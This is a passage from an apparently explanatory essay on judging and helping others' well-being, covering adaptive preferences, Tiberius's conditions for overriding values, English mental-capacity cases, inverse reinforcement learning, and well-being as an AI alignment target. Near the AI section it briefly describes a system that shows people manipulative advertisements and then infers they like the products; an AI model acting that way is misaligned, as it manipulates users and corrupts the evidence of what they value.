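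A defender of the method could reply that Nina's neighbours enforce one particular form of a common value, whereas common values are supposed to be abstract enough to take many forms. Ruth can assume that Nina values her family without assuming that she values obeying her father. She could, for example, help Nina see more of a sister who is kind to her. Security and health are also on the list, and the beatings damage both, so a helper who considers the whole list will notice that something is wrong.

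But the reply doesn't cover norms whose harm is less obvious than a beating. If Nina's father never hit her, but she gave up a nursing course because of a norm that daughters don't study, this wouldn't clearly be bad for her by any of the common values. She might even have more comfort and security at home.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has formed it by adjusting to a lack of good options. Jon Elster introduced the idea through Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster objects that the fox changes his mind without reflection because the grapes are out of reach, while Martha Nussbaum objects that he settles for something worse than he could have had.

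Amartya Sen gives the example of a housewife whose husband dominates her and who has learned to want no more than she can expect to get. Her desires are satisfied and she may be cheerful, but Sen thinks it would be wrong to conclude that she is doing well. He therefore prefers to judge people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum draws a similar conclusion and lists what those abilities should include.

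In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader describes adaptive preferences as cases in which people perpetuate, or content themselves with, their own oppression and deprivation. She argues against defining them as failures of autonomy, because officials who think poor women's choices aren't really their own are likely to stop listening to those women. She prefers to define adaptive preferences by their effect on a person's well-being, with a conception of well-being that leaves room for different cultures' ideas of a good life. On this approach, Ruth could take Nina's reasons for staying seriously and still believe that staying is bad for her.

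Not every bad choice under oppression is adaptive. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* considers a woman who can't feed her daughter and marries a man with a steady income so that the child will survive. It argues that she has made a forced trade and that her preference for the marriage isn't adaptive, though many writers would say it is. A helper who tried to correct her values would be wasting her time, because she needs food for the child. Nina may likewise have no illusions about her father and stay because she can't pay rent.

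Not every adaptation is a mistake. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences people have formed this way are fully rational, and that people can tell the worthy ones from the rest by appraising their own preferences. If Martin comes to prefer small concerts because he can't stand in a crowd, he can think about how this happened and be quite happy with it. The fox would find it harder to be happy with how he came to think the grapes were sour. This test works less well when a person has also learned from a norm how to appraise herself, as when Nina reflects on her wish to obey and concludes that it reflects well on her.

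### The happy slave

Tiberius's 2018 book discusses the extreme case of a slave who values his servitude. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to accept that a life of slavery could go well for someone who values it only because he has adapted to oppression. Tiberius allows that it could under certain conditions, but under her theory a critic can look for problems among the slave's other values.

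In most cases the critic could easily find something the slave values that slavery puts at risk. An owner can sell the children a slave loves, or send a man who takes pride in his carpentry to work in the fields. Tiberius measures fulfilment over a whole life, so a man whose owner can take away whatever he cares about has poor prospects of it, even if he is cheerful today. The critic can argue this without claiming that freedom is good for everyone, whether or not they value it.

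Judging what is good for a person from widely shared values fails for a slave whose owner treats him well all his life and who cares about nothing that the owner would deny him. A subjectivist might then ask what he would value if he had grown up free. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that subjectivists should not use ideal conditions such as autonomy to erase or replace attitudes that people have adapted to their circumstances. This argument has some force, because the slave has not lived the life that would have given him a free man's values, and fulfilling them now might mean nothing to him.

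A helper can also separate the slave's interests from questions of justice. The chapter *Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes adaptive preferences that are a bad guide to what is good for a person from those that are a bad guide to just policy. A contented slave may be right that he is doing well, but slavery would still be unjust, and his contentment would give lawmakers no reason to keep it. Similarly, a man may have only a weak claim to other people's help with his monument, however much it matters to him.

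This distinction is more useful to a legislator than to a neighbour. Ruth wants to know what would be good for Nina, and she has no say over the norms in Nina's family.

### Finding a standard for correction

Ruth seems to face a dilemma. If she trusts the values that Nina's society approves of, she may help keep Nina where she is. If she doesn't, she needs some standard for deciding which of those values are bad for people, and relying on common values was supposed to make such a standard unnecessary.

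She might try distrusting anyone who has adapted to hard circumstances, but then she would be dismissing Anita again. Barnes objects that the same reasoning would let people explain away the testimony of anyone who says they are happy to be gay or happy to be a woman. Marsh thinks Barnes overstates the force of this objection, though he agrees that quick dismissals of disabled people are often unjust. Barnes's demand for independent evidence is reasonable in any case. Anita's adaptation to deafness does not show that deafness is bad for her, and we can't assume that it is, because that is the point in dispute.

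Nina's case has more of that evidence. She is in pain and frightened, which counts against her situation on every mainstream theory of well-being, and parts of her situation conflict with things she already cares about. Her father would punish her for choosing differently, whereas nobody punishes Anita for wanting to hear. Ruth can also look for people who have lived both ways. Someone who could once hear and is glad to be deaf can tell her more about deafness than Anita can, and a woman who has left a violent home can tell her more about living in one than a woman who has never spent a night away from hers.

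These checks do rely on a standard, since Ruth has to assume that pain and fear are bad and that people choose more reliably when nobody threatens them. Supporters of most theories could accept these assumptions, but because they are so minimal, the checks detect only severe oppression. Ruth can't use them to decide whether Nina was wrong to give up the nursing course. For that, she would need something closer to Nussbaum's list or to Hooker's account of autonomy, which requires a variety of important options, and she would then be taking a side in the dispute between theories.

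Even by a correct standard, what is good for a person may change over their life. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in their life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences deeply change what people value. Nina's mother gave up her own plans at twenty because daughters didn't study. She is now sixty and proud of the household she has run, and most of what she cares about is in it. Accepting the norm at twenty may have been bad for her, but abandoning it now could be worse for her than keeping it.

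## When a helper may go against a person's present values

To justify acting, a helper needs more than a correct judgement about what is good for someone. Even if Nina would be better off away from her father, as Ruth believes, Ruth may have no right to take her out of the house against her will. Similarly, a bus passenger who overhears a phone call may correctly conclude that the caller is marrying the wrong person, but should still keep quiet.

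### What it costs to override someone's values

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius argues that going against people's values usually harms them in some way, even if the helper is right about what is good for them. People stop confiding in a friend who criticizes their choices too much, and don't turn to that friend when things go badly. If Ruth tells Nina every week that she should leave home, Nina may stop mentioning the beatings, and would then have nobody to call when she decided to leave.

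Professionals who override a client's values can make the client feel disrespected and less willing to trust other professionals. They may also violate the obligations of their role.

People who give up an unsuitable value also lose the rewards of pursuing it. Success of almost any kind brings some pleasure and a sense of accomplishment. Jane may never write a good novel, but she probably enjoys finishing a chapter. If a friend talks her out of writing, she loses that enjoyment at once, and she gets something in return only if another art suits her better.

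These are all losses of well-being, so they count against interfering only when they outweigh the benefit. Someone who thinks Nina has a right to run her own life could object to interference even when it would do her good. Haybron and Tiberius's argument from respect, which they made about public policy, is closer to that objection.

### Tiberius's four conditions

Tiberius thinks it can make sense to discount, ignore or override a person's present values when four conditions hold:

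1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has an appropriate relationship with the person.
4. The helper is in a good position to know whether the first three conditions hold.

Her examples of harmful values include those of someone who has become addicted to drugs or joined a cult, whose health or even life may be at risk. Values that are merely imperfect give a helper much less reason to interfere. The second condition rules out efforts that would achieve nothing. If Jane will never give up her dream of being a writer, a long campaign to talk her out of it would only annoy her.

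The third condition depends on trust, intimacy, skill in raising sensitive subjects, and how far the two people's lives are intertwined. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does but no longer trust each other's motives. Parents often want the best for their grown children but still see them as the children they once were. A therapist needs less intimacy because of professional knowledge. Spouses have more reason to speak up than most friends do because they share each other's burdens.

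In her blog post about Liam, who is marrying a controlling man, Tiberius suggests that his therapist can probably be blunt with him. His mother might be just as right about the fiancé as the therapist is, but she has never really accepted that Liam is gay, so he would suspect her motives. She would probably help most by saying nothing.

Tiberius offers the conditions as a guide both to assessing people's well-being and to trying to improve it, but the third condition seems to apply only to trying to improve it. Liam's mother, for example, doesn't need a special relationship with him to notice that he is unhappy.

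The third condition also matters less in an emergency. If Ruth heard Nina's father hitting Nina, she could call the police without first asking how intimate she and Nina were, because stopping the assault wouldn't require changing anything Nina values.

### From advice to force

A helper can give advice, offer alternatives, withdraw support, intervene directly, coerce or use force. Tiberius says the four conditions become stricter as help becomes more intrusive, because more is at stake.

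Martin wants to stay in his flat, but Ruth thinks he would be better off in supervised housing. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that moving would make him ten units better off if she is right and ten units worse off if she is wrong. If she only tells him about the housing, he has a 30% chance of moving if she is right and a 10% chance if she is wrong. Telling him then brings an average gain of three units if she is right and an average loss of one if she is wrong, so it is worth doing if she is more than 25% sure she is right.

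Ruth could instead persuade Martin's landlord to end the lease. Martin would then have to move, and anger and lost trust would leave him another four units worse off whether or not she is right. In total, he would gain six units if she is right and lose fourteen if she is wrong. She would have to be more than 70% sure for this to be better than doing nothing, and more than about 81% sure for it to be better than advising him.

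Advice does better here partly because Martin can reject bad advice. He loses that protection if he is forced, so the helper's knowledge has to be much better. The benefit also has to be larger. If supervised housing would make him only three units better off, forcing him to move would leave him worse off overall, even if Ruth were certain that the housing suited him.

These sums leave out any right Martin has to decide where he lives, and they don't show that Ruth may go to the landlord if she is 90% sure. People also tend to be overconfident in their judgements, which is a reason to require more certainty than the calculated figure.

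### What a friend may do for Joe

Joe, the gay evangelical Christian, deeply values a church that rejects his sexuality. Tiberius began thinking about such cases after reading *Living the Good Lie*, a 2011 New York Times Magazine article. She says she would probably try to talk Joe into joining a different church, given her own beliefs about religions like his.

It is unclear whether Joe meets the first condition, because how badly his values conflict depends on how much he wants a romantic relationship. Any harm also comes from the combination of two values, so a friend who wants to reduce it has to decide which one should change.

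The second condition is harder to meet. Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would lead to eternal damnation. If he changed churches while still believing this, he might have a partner but be terrified. A friend who proposes the move has to ask both whether Joe could bring himself to go and whether his belief could change.

Joe trusts his friend enough to discuss the problem, so the relationship looks appropriate. But a friend who doesn't understand what the church means to Joe doesn't meet the fourth condition.

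So the conditions don't support a campaign to get Joe out of his church, let alone forcing him out, for example by telling the pastor that Joe is gay. They probably do allow the friend to ask Joe what he is most afraid of, or to mention a church that welcomes gay members. Tiberius doesn't object to trying to change Joe's mind, but she thinks it is hard to know what would help him, and that a theory of well-being should explain why.

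### Whether a stranger and a friend should use the same standard

Helpers in different roles also ask different questions about how someone is doing. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova argued in *Doing Well in the Circumstances* (2013) that people judge well-being by different standards in different situations, and even treat it as consisting of different things.

Her later example is Masha, a heavily pregnant woman who slips on the ice. Alexandrova thinks three people can reach different conclusions about how Masha is doing and all be right. A passer-by who asks how she is concludes that she is fine because she isn't in terrible pain and can get home. A close friend who asks the same question concludes that she is not doing well, because the friend is considering whether Masha is depressed and whether she is fulfilling her hopes. A social worker who visits new parents judges that she is doing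 well because she has money and people to rely on.

She explains this with contextualism, the view that "well-being" means something different in each case. In her 2017 book, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she tells inquirers to consider their relationship to the person whose well-being they are asking about, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A passer-by who asked Masha about her hopes would be using the wrong standard.

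Many philosophers think there can be only one right answer to how well someone's life is going. *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities* uses the term "well-being monism" for the related view that at most one theory of well-being is true. In *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, Fletcher (2019) accepts part of Alexandrova's case, namely that how much well-being counts as "doing well" depends on the context, just as how much height counts as "tall" does. A visitor may tell an accident victim that he is doing really well, meaning well for someone who was recently in a bad accident.

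But Fletcher denies that well-being itself changes with context. He thinks the passer-by and the friend are judging different aspects of Masha's well-being, and the social worker is checking resources that usually lead to it. If a philosopher asked the social worker whether money and company were all there was to a good life, she would presumably say no. Hawkins (2019) similarly argues that words such as "good", "well" and "fine" are very flexible, so people's different uses of them don't show that there are several kinds of well-being.

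The two sides disagree about what happens when the social worker says that Masha is doing well and the friend says that she isn't. The social worker and the friend seem to contradict each other, which is hard to explain if they mean different things by "doing well". A contextualist could answer that once they start talking they share a context, and the social worker should then adopt the friend's standard. But the social worker would probably say that she hadn't known about the depression, as if it had been relevant all along, which fits Fletcher's view better.

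In practice, both views allow a stranger to ask less than a friend. Alexandrova thinks the helper's role affects which judgement is correct, while Fletcher thinks it affects only which parts of a person's life the helper has reason to look into. When Ruth meets Martin on the stairs, she can ask about his hip without asking about his hopes, but on Fletcher's view she shouldn't conclude from his healed hip that he is doing well.

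### The best-interests test in English law

A doctor who wants to operate on an unwilling patient faces the same problem as Joe's friend, with much more at stake. In England and Wales, whether the doctor may operate depends first on whether the patient can make the decision. Capable adults may refuse any treatment, however unwise the refusal, and a doctor who operates without their consent commits a criminal assault (Jackson, 2015, *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*). So even a surgeon who met all of Tiberius's conditions could not lawfully operate on Martin's hip against his will.

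The Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers decisions made for people who can't make them themselves. It presumes that people have capacity, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that they lack it. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Anyone who then decides for them must do so in their best interests.

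The Act doesn't define best interests. It requires the decision-maker to consider:

- the person's past and present wishes and feelings
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision
- other factors the person would be likely to consider
- the views of carers and others interested in the person's welfare, where it is practicable and appropriate to ask them.

The decision-maker must also involve the person as far as is reasonably practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive option would work just as well. To use restraint, the helper must also reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. As Tiberius recommends, the law is stricter about more forceful help, but it doesn't require the helper to be a friend.

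This test differs from asking what the patient would have chosen, a question surrogates often get wrong. It is also not limited to the patient's well-being, since the factors a patient would consider may include concern for other people.

### David James and the reasonable patient

David James had been a professional musician for over fifty years. He went into hospital in May 2012 and caught an infection there. By December he had suffered a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and he needed a ventilator to breathe. He was very weak and had little awareness, but he recognized his family, kissed his wife when she leaned towards him, and smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper.

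The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which decides such cases, to declare that three treatments would not be in his interests if he got worse. These were strong drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and attempts to restart his heart. His doctors all agreed, but his family thought he would want to keep fighting.

An independent specialist at first advised stopping even James's current treatment, because James would never work as a musician again, but later withdrew this advice. Music clearly mattered a great deal to James, but he still had his family. The trial judge, Peter Jackson, thought those arguing against treatment undervalued his family life, and refused to make the declaration.

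The Court of Appeal reversed the decision after James's condition had become much worse, and he died ten days later. One of its judges, Sir Alan Ward, held that treatment was futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least easing the life-threatening illness, and that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Another, Lady Justice Arden, said that if the court was unsure of a patient's wishes, it should assume he would act as a reasonable person would. She thought a reasonable person would refuse these treatments.

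In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, Hale (2013) gave the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment and disagreed with both. She began with a strong presumption that it is in a person's best interests to stay alive. But she also held that decision-makers must consider the patient's own point of view, so what a reasonable patient would think can't settle the question. Treatment may be worth giving if it would return someone to a life he would regard as worthwhile, even if he would still be seriously ill.

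Like the inference from common values, Arden's rule uses what people in general would want to fill a gap in what the court knows about one person. Hale also fills the gap with a presumption, but hers favoured keeping James alive, while Arden's favoured letting him die. The choice of default therefore matters a great deal. An advantage of the presumption in favour of life is that a judge can apply it without first deciding what is reasonable.

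The presumption also fitted what the court knew about James. Lawyers on both sides agreed that he would probably want treatment until it became hopeless. Hale nevertheless dismissed his widow's appeal, because by the time of the Court of Appeal's decision he had very little chance of regaining even the limited life he had been leading in hospital. She added that the wishes of a patient who lacks capacity don't always prevail, any more than a capable patient's do. No court can order doctors to provide whatever a patient wants.

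### Mr B's refusal

In the second case, staying alive conflicted with what the patient said he wanted. Mr B was 73 and had lived alone, collecting books, paintings, clocks and radios. Diabetes had led to a foot infection that had reached the bone. A surgeon expected him to die within a week or two at most without an amputation. With one, he might live about three years, though the doctor who gave that figure called it a very approximate guess.

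Mr B had been mentally ill for most of his adult life and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He had refused the operation for about a year. Jackson, who had also tried James's case, found that Mr B lacked capacity, partly because he believed his leg would recover with proper care. The hospital argued that his wishes and religious beliefs should count for very little because they were closely connected with the cause of his incapacity.

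Jackson held that the wishes of someone without capacity should not automatically count for less, and that there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight they may have. Mr B's beliefs had been part of him for so long that Jackson thought it made no more sense to imagine him without them than to imagine "an unmusical Mozart".

He still gave considerable weight to the general value of life, and started from the same presumption as Hale. He counted three points in favour of surgery: Mr B's death was avoidable, his life before hospital had not been unacceptable to him, and he might adapt. The surgeon had seen similar patients come to terms with losing a limb.

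But the operation could not give Mr B his old life back. He would never live in his own home again, and would probably go to a nursing home, which he dreaded because his partner had died in one. Recovery would take up much of the time he had left. Doctors would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and he would then have to cooperate with them in rehabilitation. The missing foot would constantly remind him that they had ignored his wishes.

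Jackson thought Mr B's central quality was his fierce independence, and concluded that it would not be in his best interests to take away what remained of it for the sake of a future he didn't want. A person has to be alive to have nearly everything else they value, but staying alive could no longer secure the independence that seemed to matter most to Mr B. Jackson left the doctors free to operate if Mr B changed his mind.

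Tiberius's conditions also weigh against overriding Mr B's values. He was in extreme danger, but he was very unlikely to change his mind, he mistrusted his doctors, and nobody could be confident that he would recover well.

The best argument against the decision is that Mr B wrongly believed his foot would heal, and a refusal based on that belief is poor evidence of what he valued. But when Jackson visited him in hospital, Mr B said that he didn't want the operation even if he was going to die. That answer doesn't depend on the mistake. Mr B could still speak for himself, so Jackson didn't have to predict his wishes as a surrogate would.

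Others who had considered the case carefully reached the opposite conclusion. A psychiatrist favoured surgery very narrowly and expected his colleagues to disagree widely. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also supported it very narrowly, but accepted that Jackson, having met Mr B, was in a better position to decide.

### How much depends on who decides

Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, welcomes the attention Jackson paid to Mr B but points out that the law did not require this result. The Act requires judges to consider a person's wishes but does not specify how much weight to give them. Series therefore thinks the outcome depends partly on the judge's own values.

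In other cases, judges have gone against what people wanted. One allowed officials to remove an autistic man with mild learning disabilities from his mother's care so that he could become more independent. Another authorized doctors to sterilize a woman by force because another pregnancy would have put her health at serious risk. Series notes that such cases often involve people with learning disabilities, and suspects that judges may see their values as less authentic.

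The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed that decision-makers should follow a person's wishes unless they have good reason not to. Jackson doubted that this would make the law more certain, because lawyers would argue about what counted as a good reason. Series thinks such a rule would at least make judges explain why they were overriding someone.

The outcome of a case like Mr B's would depend on how the rule is written. Ireland's 2015 law on decision-making requires helpers to follow a person's will and preferences as far as is practicable, which would probably have led to the same decision. Australia's law reform body proposed allowing a representative to override a person's will and preferences where necessary to prevent harm. Under that rule, a court could have ordered the amputation, because Mr B would soon have died without it. As of April 2026, the English Act contained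 neither rule.

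## Learning what a person values from their behaviour

Jackson learned a lot about Mr B from how he had lived, including his years alone with his clocks and radios. If Ruth watched Martin closely enough, perhaps she could work out what he values without making assumptions about what most people value. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for inferring people's goals from their actions, and a phone can record far more of what Martin does than a neighbour can see.

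### From choices to goals

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices "revealed preferences". If Martin could afford either a concert ticket or a restaurant meal and bought the ticket, he revealed that he preferred the concert. This inference depends on conditions like Hausman's, for example that Martin knew what both evenings would be like.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but much harder to write for cleaning a table. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore proposed in 2000 that a machine could start from the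 behaviour of someone who already does the task and look for a reward function that explains it.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this method with a very similar method from economics. In both, researchers typically try a reward function, work out how someone pursuing it would act, compare this with what people did, and adjust the function until the two match. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

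Because people don't choose the same thing every time, most versions of the method assume that they choose better options more often. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose Martin walks to the shops through the park on 73% of days and along the main road on 27%. The park is then better for him by

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1 unit.

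But Martin would also choose the park on 73% of days if it were two units better and his choices were twice as erratic. We therefore can't tell from his walks alone how much he would mind if the council closed the park.

### Three explanations of a quiet Thursday

To infer what Martin wants from what he does, an observer also has to know how he turns his wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a planner, which includes all of a person's skill, habits and biases. They argue that an observer can't recover both a person's wants and their planner from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

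Suppose Martin stays in every Thursday. At least three explanations fit:

| What Martin wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay in | He does what gets him what he wants | Stays in |
| To go out | He does the opposite of what would get him what he wants | Stays in |
| Nothing in particular | He would stay in whatever he wanted | Stays in |

The same trick works for Martin's whole life. An observer can give a reward of 1 to everything he does and 0 to everything he doesn't, and describe him as perfectly rational. Reversing the rewards and describing him as perfectly anti-rational predicts the same behaviour. A planner that ignores goals also predicts it, and since that planner can be combined with any goal, watching Martin doesn't rule out any goal.

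Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose among the three in the table, because all of them are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Martin's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour itself. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to that minimum.

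A sensible explanation of Martin would probably take a longer program, because it would have to record which of his choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would contain a great many facts like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation needs a longer program but don't prove it, partly because nobody has formally defined "sensible explanation".

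Their argument about opposites is stronger. Whatever the correct explanation of Martin's behaviour is, reversing both his goal and his planner gives another explanation that is almost as simple. So an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether Martin wants company or wants to avoid it.

Both arguments depend on which programming language the observer uses, since a contrived language could express the correct explanation very briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that reasonable languages would not do this, though what makes a language reasonable is an open question. Simplicity may still be useful in practice, because real observers see only some of what a person does, and a simple goal may help them predict the rest. But correctly predicting that Martin will stay in next Thursday doesn't show that staying in is good for him.

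The mistakes could be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if a machine can't narrow down a person's goal, whatever it does for that person will be, under some possible goal, at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

People still judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they didn't learn from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that Martin probably values health and friendship. So Ruth would still need something like the common values to interpret what she sees.

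Knowing a person's reasoning as well as her behaviour might help show what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand against a man she may be in love with. She might want to win his money and think that the odds favour her. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the better cards. She makes the same bet in both cases, but her reasoning is different. An observer who could read her thoughts would still have to know which were about the cards and which were about the man.

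### Assuming that people choose well

Ruth could rule out the stranger explanations by assuming that Martin usually does what serves his goals, but some ambiguity would remain. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even a nearly optimal agent's behaviour can't distinguish between sets of rewards that differ only by certain transfers between situations. Suppose we add five units to Martin's reward for arriving at the rehearsal hall and take five away when he leaves. Ignoring any discount for delay, the total reward for every evening that starts and ends at home stays the same. Martin will therefore act as he did before, so his comings and goings can't fully show which part of the evening he enjoys.

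*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by such transfers or in situations that never arise. If Martin has never had the chance to teach, a record of his life can't show directly whether he would find it rewarding. This matters because a helper often wants to offer something new.

Researchers can get a single answer by adding a convention, such as setting the reward of one option to zero, but this doesn't provide any new evidence that the answer is right.

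People may also choose badly, or the observer may be wrong about their options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people don't decide in the way a model assumes, the model can still give a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that if researchers leave something out of a model, people's beliefs and constraints can look like preferences. For example, a program with no information about Martin's budget might infer that he prefers buses to taxis when he can't afford taxis.

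### A man who smokes every day

Leo smokes every day. He may value smoking more than the health he loses by it, or he may value his health more but lack self-control.

Suppose each explanation gives a 98% chance that Leo will smoke on any particular day, and that Ruth starts out 70% sure that he lacks self-control. After watching him smoke for 30 days in a row, she should be

(0.7 × 0.98³⁰) ÷ (0.7 × 0.98³⁰ + 0.3 × 0.98³⁰) = 0.7,

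or 70% sure. The evidence cancels out because both explanations predict it equally well. If she had started at 30%, she would still be at 30%, and watching him for ten years wouldn't help.

So Ruth's verdict comes entirely from what she assumed at the start. She may have reasoned that nearly everyone values health. That makes it likely that Leo does too, but it doesn't show that he values health more than smoking. She also has to assume how he weighs the two, because she can't infer that from the values people share.

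A program can better infer what people value if its designers tell it which weaknesses people have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. In the simplest version of its formula, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the number of days they have to wait for it. Someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110 ÷ 2 = 55, and takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, the person compares 100 ÷ 31 ≈ 3.2 with 110 ÷ 32 ≈ 3.4 and plans to wait for the $110, but changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes.

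Evans and colleagues applied this to a diner who chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard program infers that the diner prefers doughnuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, because the diner might have set out for the café and given in to temptation on the way. They also showed people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain similar behaviour. People rated temptation highest as an explanation.

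This is some evidence that the program reasons as people do, but both could be making the same mistake. The program's designers chose to include temptation as a possible explanation. If they had instead included a tendency to overvalue virtuous food, the program might have explained away the trip to the café.

### Paying to quit

The diners in this research are either "naive" or "sophisticated". A naive diner doesn't expect to be tempted, so she takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in on the way. A sophisticated diner knows that she will be tempted and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Someone who preferred doughnuts would have no reason to go the long way, so the detour is better evidence of what the sophisticated diner values than her meal is.

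*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, reports a trial in the Philippines that gave smokers a similar choice. A bank offered some smokers an account into which they could deposit their own money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. About 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. Six months later, smokers who had been offered it were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who hadn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it helped more than a quarter of them to quit.

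A contented smoker has little reason to sign such a contract, since it can cost him money and can't earn him any. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of smokers who value their health more but lack self-control would sign, compared with 1% of contented smokers. If Leo signs, Ruth's confidence that he lacks self-control should rise from 70% to about 97%. If he refuses, it should fall only to about 67%, because most smokers of both kinds refuse. Even if he lacks self-control, Leo might refuse because he doesn't have the money or because, like the first diner, he naively expects to quit without help.

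Ruth has to interpret even the signature, by assuming that Leo expressed his values when he signed the contract in January and not when he lit a cigarette in March. An anti-rational Leo would still fit all the facts. But if he also says that he regrets smoking, and seems ashamed when his daughter mentions it, his judgment and emotions match the signature. On Tiberius's theory, judgment and emotion are part of valuing something, so they are stronger evidence than another month of watching him smoke. His words alone would be weaker evidence, because people know that they are supposed to want to quit.

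Suppose that a year later Leo stops talking about quitting. He may have lost heart or changed his mind about what matters to him. Lang (2025) calls this the "Anchoring Problem" in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, which discusses AI systems that advise users according to the users' own values. An adviser that always follows the user's latest wishes will go along with every lapse, while one that sticks to the original wishes will ignore real changes. Lang recommends combining what users say with data on their behaviour, because behavioural data need interpretation and people can deceive themselves. The adviser should then point out any conflict between the two and reason about it with the user. Leo could explain that he is 74 and would rather enjoy his remaining years than spend them craving cigarettes, a reason his purchase records would not show.

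### Well-being as a target for AI systems

A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour can also change that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. This is one reason to give AI systems a target other than observed preferences.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compared several possible targets for AI alignment, including instructions, revealed preferences and well-being. He thought people agree fairly widely on some ingredients of well-being, such as health, security and social relationships. But knowing what is good for each person does not settle what a system should do when one person's gain is another's loss. Gabriel favoured principles that people with different moral views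 could accept as fair.

Some developers nevertheless include well-being among their aims. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic tells the model to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. The company treats flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, but also warns against paternalism and moralizing. It considers reliance on the model acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

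This approach combines a default based on what people generally know about being good for someone with deference to the individual, much as Tiberius does. It shares her theory's difficulty that nobody can observe what a user would endorse on reflection. A company's statement of its aims is also not evidence that its model achieves them.

### Scoring answers on seven dimensions

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which is meant to measure how well language models support people's well-being. The benchmark uses the six domains in VanderWeele's longer list and adds faith and spirituality. More than three-quarters of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer, including one about which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to build good credit.

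Other language models, acting as experts on each dimension, judge the advice. Each dimension gets three scores: the percentage of factual questions the tested model answers correctly, the quality of its advice on that dimension, and how well its answers to other questions serve that dimension when relevant. Hilliard and colleagues take the geometric mean of the three scores for each dimension, then the geometric mean of the seven results. A geometric mean multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root, so one low score reduces it more than it would an ordinary average.

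OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100. Its scores were 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. Without the faith score, its overall score would have been about 78. No model reached 90, the target Hilliard and colleagues set and call somewhat arbitrary. The newest model dates from June 2025, so the scores don't describe current systems.

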